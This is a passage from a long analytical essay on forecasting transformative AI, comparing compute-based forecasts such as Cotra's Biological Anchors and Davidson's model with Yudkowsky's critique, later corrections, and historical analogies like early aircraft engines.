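A defender of effective compute can also reply that an insight is just algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander discusses this reply in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten about the forecast of that name. With vastly more compute than exists, a program could play Go by searching every possible line of play. On this view, every better Go program is a more efficient way of doing something that was already possible in principle.

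Forecasters can count a discovery as a gain in algorithmic efficiency after it happens, but they can't use the earlier trend to predict when it will come. Go, for example, has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so a computer that could examine 10³⁰ of them would fall 140 orders of magnitude short of examining them all. At the worked example's rate of 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, algorithmic progress would take about 290 years to close that gap. Yet a program beat one of the world's best players in 2016, because researchers had found a way to play extremely well while examining a tiny fraction of the game.

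Alexander also offers a parody. A Victorian scientist observes that the moon travels through space and is 220 miles across, give or take a factor of ten. He concludes that ships will travel through space once they are 220 miles across, and extrapolates from the growth of ocean liners. If anyone objects, he can say that you could always stand a ship on its end and climb it, and that real spaceships will merely be more efficient.

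### Yudkowsky's argument against a fixed threshold

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most detailed case against forecasts like Moravec's. Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, imagines arguing with a series of forecasters. Each estimates the computation used by a brain, by evolution or by the training of a brain-sized network, and predicts AI for the year when hardware reaches that figure.

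His argument starts from what a forecaster would need to know. The date depends on how much computing power is available over time, how quickly knowledge about AI grows, and how much power an AI requires at each level of knowledge. AI becomes possible in the first year t when

compute available in year t ≥ compute required with the knowledge of year t

Forecasters have good data on how much computing power is available, but not on how much transformative AI requires. Since the first is rising and the second is falling, they can be confident that the two will meet and still have no idea when. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exact, nobody could predict the date without knowing today's minimum.

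Moravec and his successors used the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. Yudkowsky replies that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for that comparison to be useful, and he thinks they use computation just as differently. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain recognises a face in roughly 100 consecutive steps, with huge numbers of neurons working in parallel. A chip can perform a billion steps in succession. It can imitate a thousand parallel operations by doing them one after another, but a thousand slow processors can't generally speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the last. Some tasks that take a brain a great deal of computation should therefore take a chip very little.

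Yudkowsky's comparison with energy is weaker than he suggests. The same program can run on an efficient chip or a wasteful one, so its energy use reveals little about what it does, whereas the number of operations is at least a property of the program. His imaginary Moravec also replies, reasonably, that evolution designs blindly, so engineers with as much computation as a brain shouldn't find it very hard to arrange it usefully. Yudkowsky answers that, by the same reasoning, supercomputers should already have matched the agility and vision of spiders. A biological estimate may still be some evidence, but it's hard to see why a forecast should centre on it.

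Yudkowsky then disputes the assumption that knowledge grows at a steady, measurable rate. The Biological Anchors forecast of 2020 assumed that better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years. He argues that this rate, applied to the past, implies that someone using the methods of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with only 8 to 16 times the compute of DeepMind's AlphaGo. He finds this not credible, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers.

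He didn't run the experiment, but he has a good historical example. The Netflix Prize was a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 separate models. Today a team with that much computing power would train one larger model, but at the time nobody had a standard way to turn much more compute into much better results. Someone had to discover how to use that computing power before anyone could predict progress from its growth.

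### Why he expected earlier dates

Yudkowsky concluded that if AI needs ideas that nobody has, it will come sooner than the hardware trend suggests, not later. Researchers are always looking for methods that need less compute, and they rarely lose knowledge once they have it, so the compute required should only fall. An estimate of that compute based on today's best method will therefore probably be too high by the time anyone can afford to use the method.

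His example is an estimate that evolution performed about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain. People who know only how to breed programs and keep the best might need that many operations to build AI. By his estimate, gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error, lowers the number by about ten orders of magnitude. In the worked example, ordinary growth would take more than nine years to provide the same gain. He expected the number to fall further, towards the much smaller number of operations needed to run a single brain.

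Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents object that an estimate that is predictably too high still sets an upper limit, so it can't be worthless. He concedes this, but maintains that biological estimates reveal very little about the date and that he expects AI well before 2050 for independent reasons. That expectation therefore depends on his general view of how research progresses, which a reader could reject while accepting everything he says about brains.

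Holden Karnofsky, whose foundation commissioned Biological Anchors, defended the upper limit in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He argued that once a brute-force route to transformative AI becomes affordable, someone will take that route or a cheaper one. The estimate therefore limits how late AI is likely to be but doesn't give an exact date. Yudkowsky had questioned whether the brute-force route works at all. He suspected that GPT's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to that design would probably succeed, given decades of further innovation. McCarthy and Moravec had similarly disagreed about whether known methods would work with enough computing power.

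Events have so far favoured Karnofsky on the method and Yudkowsky on the date. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that scaling laws had mostly held and that no discovery had made the old measurements useless. Alexander considered models that reason at length before answering too small a change to count. But most forecasts had moved from the 2050s to between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would produce transformative AI quickly, or it would take so long that researchers would find something better first. The first seems to be happening, so he was right to expect earlier dates even though no new paradigm has appeared.

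Yudkowsky mentioned mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of a large network is used for each word, as the kind of idea that could upset a forecast, but he doubted that this one would succeed. It has since become a standard technique, and forecasters count it as algorithmic progress. Evidently, some discoveries that look like jumps to the people working on them don't show up as breaks in the overall trend.

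### Whether AI needs another big idea

Yudkowsky's refusal to extrapolate makes most sense if invention is a search with occasional jumps. Researchers try many approaches, most of which fail, and occasionally someone finds one that works but that nobody had been measuring. Before 2006, adding layers to a neural network usually made it harder to train without making it better. A graph of results from that period would not have shown that deep networks were about to dominate the field.

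Several prominent researchers think AI needs another jump of this kind. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes their competing proposals. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says scaling language models won't be enough to reach human-level AI. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to build world models, which learn to predict the consequences of actions. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, has raised a similar sum for systems that learn entirely from their own experience. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, wants to combine language models with explicit concepts that a system can revise after training. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

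Their best evidence is that machines need far more experience than people to learn the same skill. A teenager in Florida can qualify for a driving licence after 50 supervised hours, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 100,000 times as many, plus billions in simulation. The comparison overstates how efficiently the teenager learns, because the teenager has already spent years learning to see and move and inherited a brain shaped by evolution, but the gap is still enormous. Current methods are therefore inefficient, though a company that can afford the extra miles may still get a competent driver.

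The evidence that language models can't produce new ideas is weaker. Cao's company presented a design for a strong, flexible, lightweight sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing as an early success. Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, produced something similar when Transformer's writer and editor gave it the same problem. World models are also at an early stage. The head of one company that builds them compared them to GPT-2, and they will need much more data to improve. Most of these researchers still want large computers, but want to run something different on them.

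Alexander thinks this debate matters less for dates than the sceptics suppose. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), he accepts for the sake of argument that AI needs a new paradigm and asks how long it will take to find one. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years can expect to last about T more. In a common version of the rule,

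chance of a new paradigm within t years = t / (T + t)

Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, appeared nine years ago, which implies an even chance of an equally important discovery within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so a discovery on that scale has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. Many people who think language models are sufficient for transformative AI expect it in about the same time.

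The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized idea takes more than 27 years, and a 10% chance that it takes more than 81, but it rests on a single interval. Alexander considers it pessimistic because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly and AI is starting to help them. On the other hand, Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* suggests that paradigms may have changed more often before 2012 because little was working, so a successful one could last longer.

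Alexander adds that a new idea would spread faster than the transformer did. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, mostly because companies had to scale up, and the big computers they needed now exist. He also expects companies to ignore new paradigms as long as scaling works. If it stops working, he thinks they will spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have, and then progress will resume where it left off.

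This last step is the weakest because it assumes that at least one of the available proposals works, which someone with the insight view would doubt. Alexander's own list of landmarks goes from multi-layer networks in 1967 to modern deep learning in 2010. For much of those 43 years, researchers had the basic proposal but couldn't make it work well because they lacked both computing power and ideas.

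### Jumps in the worked example

In the worked example, supply grows twelvefold a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude, and closes a gap of six orders of magnitude in 5.6 years. The wait would be 2.8 years if the real threshold were a thousand times lower, and 8.3 years if it were a thousand times higher. A forecaster would have to misjudge the threshold by almost 22 orders of magnitude to be wrong by 20 years. Yudkowsky's point that nobody knows the threshold is therefore much weaker while supply grows this fast, provided that some finite threshold exists.

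A discovery that makes compute 100 times as effective removes two orders of magnitude, which shortens the forecast to 4 / 1.08 ≈ 3.7 years. It doesn't matter when in those 3.7 years the discovery comes. If it comes after that but before year 5.6, there is already enough hardware to use it, so transformative AI becomes possible on the day of the discovery.

The forecast changes more if existing methods can't produce transformative AI at any scale. Suppose it needs one further idea as well as the millionfold increase in computing power, and researchers have a 10% chance of finding the idea each year. Transformative AI then arrives once both the computing power and the idea are available.

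| Assumption | Years until transformative AI is possible |
|---|---|
| Original worked example | 5.6 |
| Threshold 1,000 times lower | 2.8 |
| Threshold 1,000 times higher | 8.3 |
| Early discovery worth a factor of 100 | 3.7 |
| One essential idea, with a 10% chance each year | median 6.6; 12% chance of more than 20 |
| One essential idea, using Lindy's law with T = 9 | median 9; 31% chance of more than 20 |

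Someone who expects progress to come in jumps can give dates only as a range of probabilities, which depends on a rate of discovery that nobody can measure. Yudkowsky declined to name a median year because he feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. He thinks people should plan on having two years' warning at most. He says anyone who claims to know more should first be able to make bold, correct predictions about the near future.

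Some sceptics reject long-range dates. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, call them "strong" sceptics and give the example of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his analysis of AI's effects to ten years. Other sceptics do extrapolate, but with curves that level off. Theodore Modis fitted such a curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to settle at around 72%, though he didn't present this as a rigorous forecast. Internet use in the United States has reached about 92%. A more cautious curve doesn't remove the uncertainty. Anyone who thinks the arrival of transformative AI can't be dated also has no grounds for saying it is far away.

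A forecaster can at least include the possibility of a missing idea. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nothing is missing, in line with Hassabis's estimate, and a 50% chance that AI needs one more idea, which researchers have a 10% chance of finding each year. Transformative AI then has a 72% chance of being possible within 5.6 years and a 6% chance of taking more than 20. If the 50% chance is instead that AI needs two more ideas, and researchers can't find the second until they have the first, the chance of waiting more than 20 years rises to about 20%.

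## The Biological Anchors forecast, which counts power and ideas together

Forecasters can account for both computing power and ideas by treating better ideas as a multiplier on compute and extrapolating the product. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI means transformative AI. Cotra wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety research and whose staff wanted to know how soon transformative AI might come. Her model estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2052.

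Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She then estimated how quickly cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and better algorithms would make training one affordable.

### From a brain to a training run

Moravec had asked when a computer would match the speed of a brain, but Cotra wanted to estimate the computation needed to train a model, which is far larger. She used the brain's speed only as a starting point, and put it at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, based on an investigation by her colleague Joe Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy. This falls between Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Sandberg's 10¹⁶. Human designs tend to be less efficient than biological ones, so she assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's speed, or 10¹⁶ FLOP a second.

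Next, Cotra estimated how many parameters such a model would have. Networks of the time typically performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they processed an input. To keep up with human speech and reaction times, a model would have to process an input between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. That is close to the number of synapses in a brain and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had.

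The cost of training is then the product of three quantities:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the number of FLOP the model uses per subjective second, meaning one second of experience at human speed. D is the number of training examples. Cotra expected D to grow as roughly the 0.8th power of the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters requires about 74% more examples. H is the effective horizon length, which is how many subjective seconds it takes to find out whether the model did well. This happens within about a second when the model predicts the next word, but might take years when it runs a company.

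Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. She therefore made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons, centred on 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year. A round figure of 10¹⁴ examples roughly reproduces her results:

short: 10¹⁶ × 32 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³¹ FLOP

medium: 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

long: 10¹⁶ × 32 million × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP

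Her own medians, which she calculated from full probability distributions, are 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸.

Training may need a long horizon because transformative work may require learning complicated new skills over months, as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over whole lifetimes, so training for it might also need very long episodes. But skills learned over short periods sometimes carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. It became so good at fast combat that its mediocre strategy hardly mattered. Developers can also have people judge each step of a long task, so training doesn't have to wait for the final outcome.

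### The other anchors and their weights

Cotra's lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. About a billion seconds pass between birth and the age of 32, so the total is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, in the most compute-intensive training run of 2019. Cotra multiplied the figure by a thousand because neural networks learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3, for instance, trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. Another reason for the increase is that babies may start with knowledge from evolution.

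For the genome anchor, Cotra noted that evolution selected genomes rather than selecting brains directly. A genome holds only about 750 megabytes and contains instructions for growing a brain. Researchers might similarly train 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters that control a much larger computation, with a horizon of several years. Training would then take 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra doubted that anyone could quickly design such a system. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, and by the same reasoning a network that learns new video games as well as a person does should cost about $2 million to train, but nobody had managed to build one despite various attempts.

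The evolution anchor covers all the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP a second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP a second, for a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. Yudkowsky used 10⁴³ for this anchor, and Astral Codex Ten gives 10⁴⁵.

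| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training costs about 1,000 times a human upbringing | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
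| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime figure is 10²⁸ rather than 10²⁷ because Cotra adjusted her distributions for what companies could already afford. If 10²⁴ FLOP had been enough, she reasoned, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least be making a lot of money from a weaker one. She ruled out everything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷. Her argument depends on companies recognising good investments. Their spending on training has risen so much since 2019 that they were probably investing too little at the time.

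Cotra gave a 90% chance that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough. By her figures, training AlphaStar took as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution, yet AlphaStar played far better than one of the earliest animals with a nervous system could. Evolution was also inefficient, since it wasn't optimized to keep populations small or to test animals only on the abilities that mattered.

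The remaining 10% is the model's main allowance for the insight view. It is the chance that none of the anchors is enough, in which case Cotra assumed that transformative AI won't arrive this century. Hassabis gave a much higher chance, 50%, that big ideas are missing, although finding them might take less than a century.

### Prices, budgets and algorithms

On the supply side, Cotra assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise to 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a limit she based on past megaprojects, and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years.

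A simplified calculation for 2050 shows how these fit together. AlphaStar's training cost about $1 million for 10²³ FLOP, so a dollar bought about 10¹⁷. Thirty years of doubling every two and a half years multiplies that by 2¹², or about 4,000. If the American economy grows 3% a year, 1% of GDP in 2050 will be about half a trillion dollars, which buys

(5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10²⁰) = 2 × 10³² FLOP

If the compute required halves every three years, algorithms will be 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as efficient after 30 years. The available compute will then be equivalent to 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP at 2020 efficiency, somewhat more than the medium-horizon anchor. Of the twelve orders of magnitude gained since AlphaStar, 5.7 come from higher spending, 3.6 from cheaper hardware and 3.0 from better algorithms.

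The full model gave about a 46% chance that enough compute would be available by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison with the results of a forecasting tournament. Astral Codex Ten summarises the rest of the distribution as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median, taking everything into account, was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in August 2022.

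### Two ways to improve the model

In Cotra's model, nothing special happens until effective compute reaches the threshold. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2023 in which AI takes over work gradually. By his central estimates, going from AI that can do 1% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can do 20% takes a hundredfold increase in effective compute, and reaching 100% takes a further ten-thousandfold increase. Meanwhile, AI helps design better chips and algorithms, and its successes attract more investment.

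At a steady growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, a ten-thousandfold increase takes 7.2 years. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson expected the feedback to shorten the step from 20% to 100% to about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. His median date for human-level AI was 2043, about ten years earlier than Cotra's.

According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson still used biological anchors to set the compute required, as did GATE, a later model from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) tried to replace the anchors with scaling laws. It estimates how much compute a model needs before its writing is indistinguishable from a human expert's over a passage of a given length.

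The mathematics is fairly simple. In a scaling law for text, the gap between a model's error and the floor measures how much the model's predictions differ from the way people really write. If the error is in natural-logarithm units per token, the gap is also the average amount of evidence that a perfect judge gains from each token about whether a person or the model wrote it. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of nine to one, or ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units of evidence. So

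tokens needed ≈ 2.2 / gap

With a gap of 0.01, the judge needs about 220 tokens, or a long paragraph. With a gap of 0.001, the judge needs about 2,200, or several pages. Human judges are less perceptive than a perfect one, so they need more text. The forecaster chooses a length, such as a scientific paper's, and extrapolates the scaling law to the compute at which a judge would still be unsure after reading that much. A model that good at imitating scientists' papers could presumably do much of their intellectual work. There may be other ways to reach the same ability with less compute, so the result is an upper limit on the compute needed.

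This approach avoids guesses about worms and genomes, but it is extremely sensitive to the exponent of the scaling law. With the made-up exponent of 0.1 from the first section, making the passage ten times longer takes 10 billion times as much compute, while with an exponent of 0.15 it takes about 5 million times as much. Researchers also have to assume that the curve holds far beyond the largest model anyone has trained. Even then, a convincing paper may not be correct science, because it can report an experiment that nobody performed.

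### How the forecast has done

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in these models with Epoch AI's measurements. According to Astral Codex Ten, he found that effective compute had been growing about 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6-fold. Physical compute alone had been growing 3.6-fold a year, compared with roughly 2.7-fold in the forecasts. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and prices but had not accounted for training runs getting longer.

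Most of the forecasts' error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year. Using Epoch AI's figure of about threefold, Crox found that the forecasts fell short by 0.47 orders of magnitude a year, of which algorithms accounted for about 0.35, or nearly three quarters. Some later measurements of algorithmic progress are much higher, such as the 16- to 60-fold in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

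Cotra's low figure came mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They trained six image-recognition networks, released between 2012 and 2019, until each was as accurate as AlexNet had been on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They then compared how much compute each had used. The most recent, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less than AlexNet. Across the six networks, the compute required halved about every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold improvement a year.

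Cotra assumed slower progress than this. She argued that researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark such as ImageNet, but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of her model's other three main components, and that some readers would reasonably adjust the figure towards faster progress.

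Scott Alexander's explanation, in Astral Codex Ten, is that matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Researchers had already found the simplest improvements, while there was still plenty of room to improve at the frontier. So ImageNet was a poor proxy, but that accounts for only part of the error. If Cotra had used the 1.7-fold rate without adjusting it, the error in her estimate of algorithmic progress would have been almost a third smaller.

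### What one wrong number does to the date

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and the middle of Cotra's distribution is around 10³⁵. The gap in 2020 was therefore about twelve orders of magnitude. With constant growth, it would close in 12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years at the expected rate and 12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years at the measured rate. The table also shows the result of correcting only one of the errors, and includes the millionfold gap from the worked example.

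| Growth assumptions | Effective compute, per year | Years for twelve orders of magnitude | Years for six |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson expected | ×3.6 | 21.6 | 10.8 |
| Physical compute corrected | ×4.9 | 17.5 | 8.7 |
| Algorithms corrected | ×8.0 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| Both corrected | ×10.7 | 11.7 | 5.8 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone removes more than eight of the ten excess years. The same mistake adds half as many years when the gap is six orders of magnitude, so errors in growth rates matter less as the threshold gets closer.

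The simplifying assumption of constant growth gives a date of 2042, 22 years after 2020. That is ten years earlier than Cotra's median, because growth in her model slows once spending approaches its limit. Over the 30 years to 2050, growth in the simplified calculation above averages only about 2.6-fold a year.

Cotra's anchors look quite different with the measured rates. If algorithms improved threefold a year between 2020 and 2025, Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That exceeds the lifetime anchor's median, yet Grok 4 was not transformative. The medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra thought most likely, was still 5.4 orders of magnitude away. At the worked example's rate of 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, that gap would close in five years, around 2030.

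Crox also got about 2030 when he reran Davidson's model, but the new growth rates account for only part of the change. With its original settings, the interactive version of the model gave about 2040. The faster growth alone moved this to late 2034. Crox then assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Under Davidson's assumptions about how automation rises with effective compute, this implied that full automation needed about 2 × 10³² FLOP at 2022 efficiency, rather than 10³⁶. With both changes, the model gave late 2028, and the average over several scenarios was 2030.

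Better data on growth only partly explains why the forecast moved to 2030, and citing it alone makes the revision look slightly better than it was. Crox also lowered the threshold by almost four orders of magnitude, based on a rough estimate of what existing AI could do. This was sensible to try, since people can at least observe existing systems, but it replaced the biological estimate instead of confirming it.

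### Critics who saw it coming

Some readers noticed the weak point early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model was mostly an elaborate way to assume that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, people will eventually have enough of it to meet almost any finite threshold, even the absurd amount needed to rerun evolution. Nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things.

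Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that Moore's law is one background assumption among many, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date given those assumptions. Cheaper hardware has mattered less than Nostalgebraist expected, since most of the growth in training compute has come from bigger budgets. But the passing remark identified the number that caused most of the forecast's error.

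Two years after Cotra, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used single values for how fast prices would fall and algorithms would improve. Using a range for each uncertain rate would have carried that uncertainty through to the forecast date.

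Cotra's distribution was already very wide, but nearly all the width came from the anchors. If she had also used a range for algorithmic progress, she would have given a much higher probability to dates around 2030. In a later study of language models, Epoch AI estimated algorithmic progress at 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year (95% interval). At those rates, and with the 2.7-fold yearly growth in physical compute that the forecasters expected, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take 10 to 18 years.

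### Whether the method failed or only a number

Alexander thinks the structure of the model held up. He writes on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra was right that AI would improve mainly through bigger computers, and that researchers could measure better algorithms as a multiple of compute. Her anchors seem to fit how far AI has come and how far it still has to go. The highest and lowest anchors also balance each other, so a forecaster who keeps only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, gets almost the same date as one who uses them all.

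He is less convincing when he rules out the short-horizon anchor. He cites the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled human time, that an AI completes with 50% success, and by early 2026 it was approaching a day. But Cotra's horizon is the length of experience a model needs *in training* before it gets useful feedback, and she expected some short-horizon skills to generalise. Models that learned largely by predicting the next token can now do nearly a day's work, which is, if anything, evidence for the short-horizon anchor. No one has tested that anchor's median of 10³¹ FLOP, which is about 80 times Grok 4's effective compute.

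One critic, replying to Alexander in 2026, rejected the whole method. Rough estimates work well when the forecaster has a fair idea of each number used. If five numbers are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, some of the errors cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2 to the power √5, or about 4.7. But if the forecaster has no idea about one of the five, the product can be wrong by any amount, however carefully they estimate the others.

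The critic argued that averaging the anchors doesn't solve this. Averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing with independent errors, as when two studies estimate how many lives mosquito nets save, and it can be a fair way to hedge between real possibilities. But it doesn't help if the process that produced the options is unsound. If an economist's forecast included a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance that aliens would share their technology, it wouldn't be more trustworthy because the two cancel out. The critic thought the process behind the anchors was unsound because it counted the calculations inside ancient nematodes, which have no obvious bearing on how to train an AI.

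This is a good objection to the threshold, but it doesn't explain the error people have found. Researchers understood algorithmic progress well enough to measure it. Cotra got it wrong because she relied on six image classifiers and adjusted the result in the wrong direction. The evolution anchor had only a 10% weight and was meant to be close to a ceiling, so a hundredfold mistake about worms would have barely moved her median.

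Alexander's own assessment is also open to question, because nobody knows yet whether the anchors were any good, and a subjective feeling about how far AI still has to go is hardly a measurement. Cotra will have been remarkably right about the hardest part if transformative AI needs about 10³⁵ FLOP at 2020 efficiency, but if it needs 10³⁰, two of her mistakes will have pushed in the same direction. The critic also faulted the model for missing the gains AI makes by computing for longer before it answers.

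Karnofsky argues, including in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that the method only limits how late transformative AI is likely to be. This view would avoid most of this dispute, since an arrival in 2030 would be consistent with such a limit. But Cotra also published probabilities, and people made plans using her median. Her model gave only about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, which is close to the date the corrected versions now treat as most likely.

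The critic judged forecasts only by whether they came true, and by that standard Yudkowsky, who had argued in 2021 for earlier dates, did better than Cotra. But one comparison between two people isn't much of a test. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

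The experts' median date for AI reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad was around 2030, and the superforecasters' was around 2035. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Like Cotra, even people with excellent forecasting records expected slower progress than occurred. But a forecaster could have predicted the Olympiad date correctly without knowing how much compute transformative AI needs.

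## Power and ideas in earlier technologies, from flight to protein folding

Nobody can yet check a forecast of transformative AI against the actual date, but the arrival dates of several earlier technologies that needed both power and ideas are known. If power determined those dates, someone tracking its supply beforehand should have been able to predict them.

### Engines and bird muscle

Moravec compared AI researchers to the pioneers of flight but gave no figures for engines. Kokotajlo supplied some in 2021. He guessed that the key quantity was an engine's power-to-weight ratio, because an aeroplane has to lift its own engine. On that guess, a forecaster in the late nineteenth century could have used bird muscle as a benchmark and predicted that flying machines would arrive within a few years of engines matching it.

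Kokotajlo gave this forecaster an imaginary opponent. The opponent objects that nobody knows how birds soar long distances without flapping or how they steer, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. People raise very similar objections about brains.

Halfway through a first draft, Kokotajlo looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that its power-to-weight ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect the power and weight of steam, piston and turbine engines. On the resulting graph, the ratio rises over time and reaches that of bird muscle at about the time of the first powered flights. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented flight, but not in which decade.

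The data are rough. Nanjajjar concentrated on engines from before 1910 and couldn't find the power or weight of many of them. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, so the engines probably had more power for their weight than the graph shows. The figure for bird muscle comes from a single species. Kokotajlo thought the graph would look much the same if that figure were wrong by a factor of two. That is true, but the date at which engines overtook birds would change.

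A bigger weakness is that he knew when the first flight took place, and people who know the answer are more likely to think of a measure that gives it. He chose the power-to-weight ratio before seeing the graph, so he didn't simply pick whichever measure fitted best. But a forecaster in 1890 might have looked at the strength of materials, the energy in a pound of fuel, or the power of a whole bird per pound of body weight, and could have got a different date from each.

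Flight is also only one case, and Kokotajlo himself called it weak evidence. One reader proposed nuclear fusion as a counterexample. The obvious things to measure in fusion are temperature and pressure. Experimental reactors were already hotter than the centre of the Sun in the 1970s, but decades later nobody had built a fusion power station. Another reader pointed out that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas only one species has evolved human intelligence, so flight may be an easier problem.

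### Langley's better engine

In 1903, Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, built an aeroplane with a far better engine than the Wrights', but the aeroplane failed to fly. Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley's Feat—and Folly* traces the engine to Stephen Balzer, who had built the first car made in New York. Langley's assistant, Charles Manly, then rebuilt it. According to Google Arts & Culture, Manly's version weighed 2.4 pounds per horsepower, the best ratio of any engine in the world until 1906, and could run for up to ten hours.

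The Wrights' engine was much less powerful. *Wright Engines & Props* gives its power as 12 horsepower at the start, falling as the engine heated up, and its weight as about 180 pounds with water and oil. Museums Victoria gives a little over 11 horsepower and 140 pounds, apparently without the liquids.

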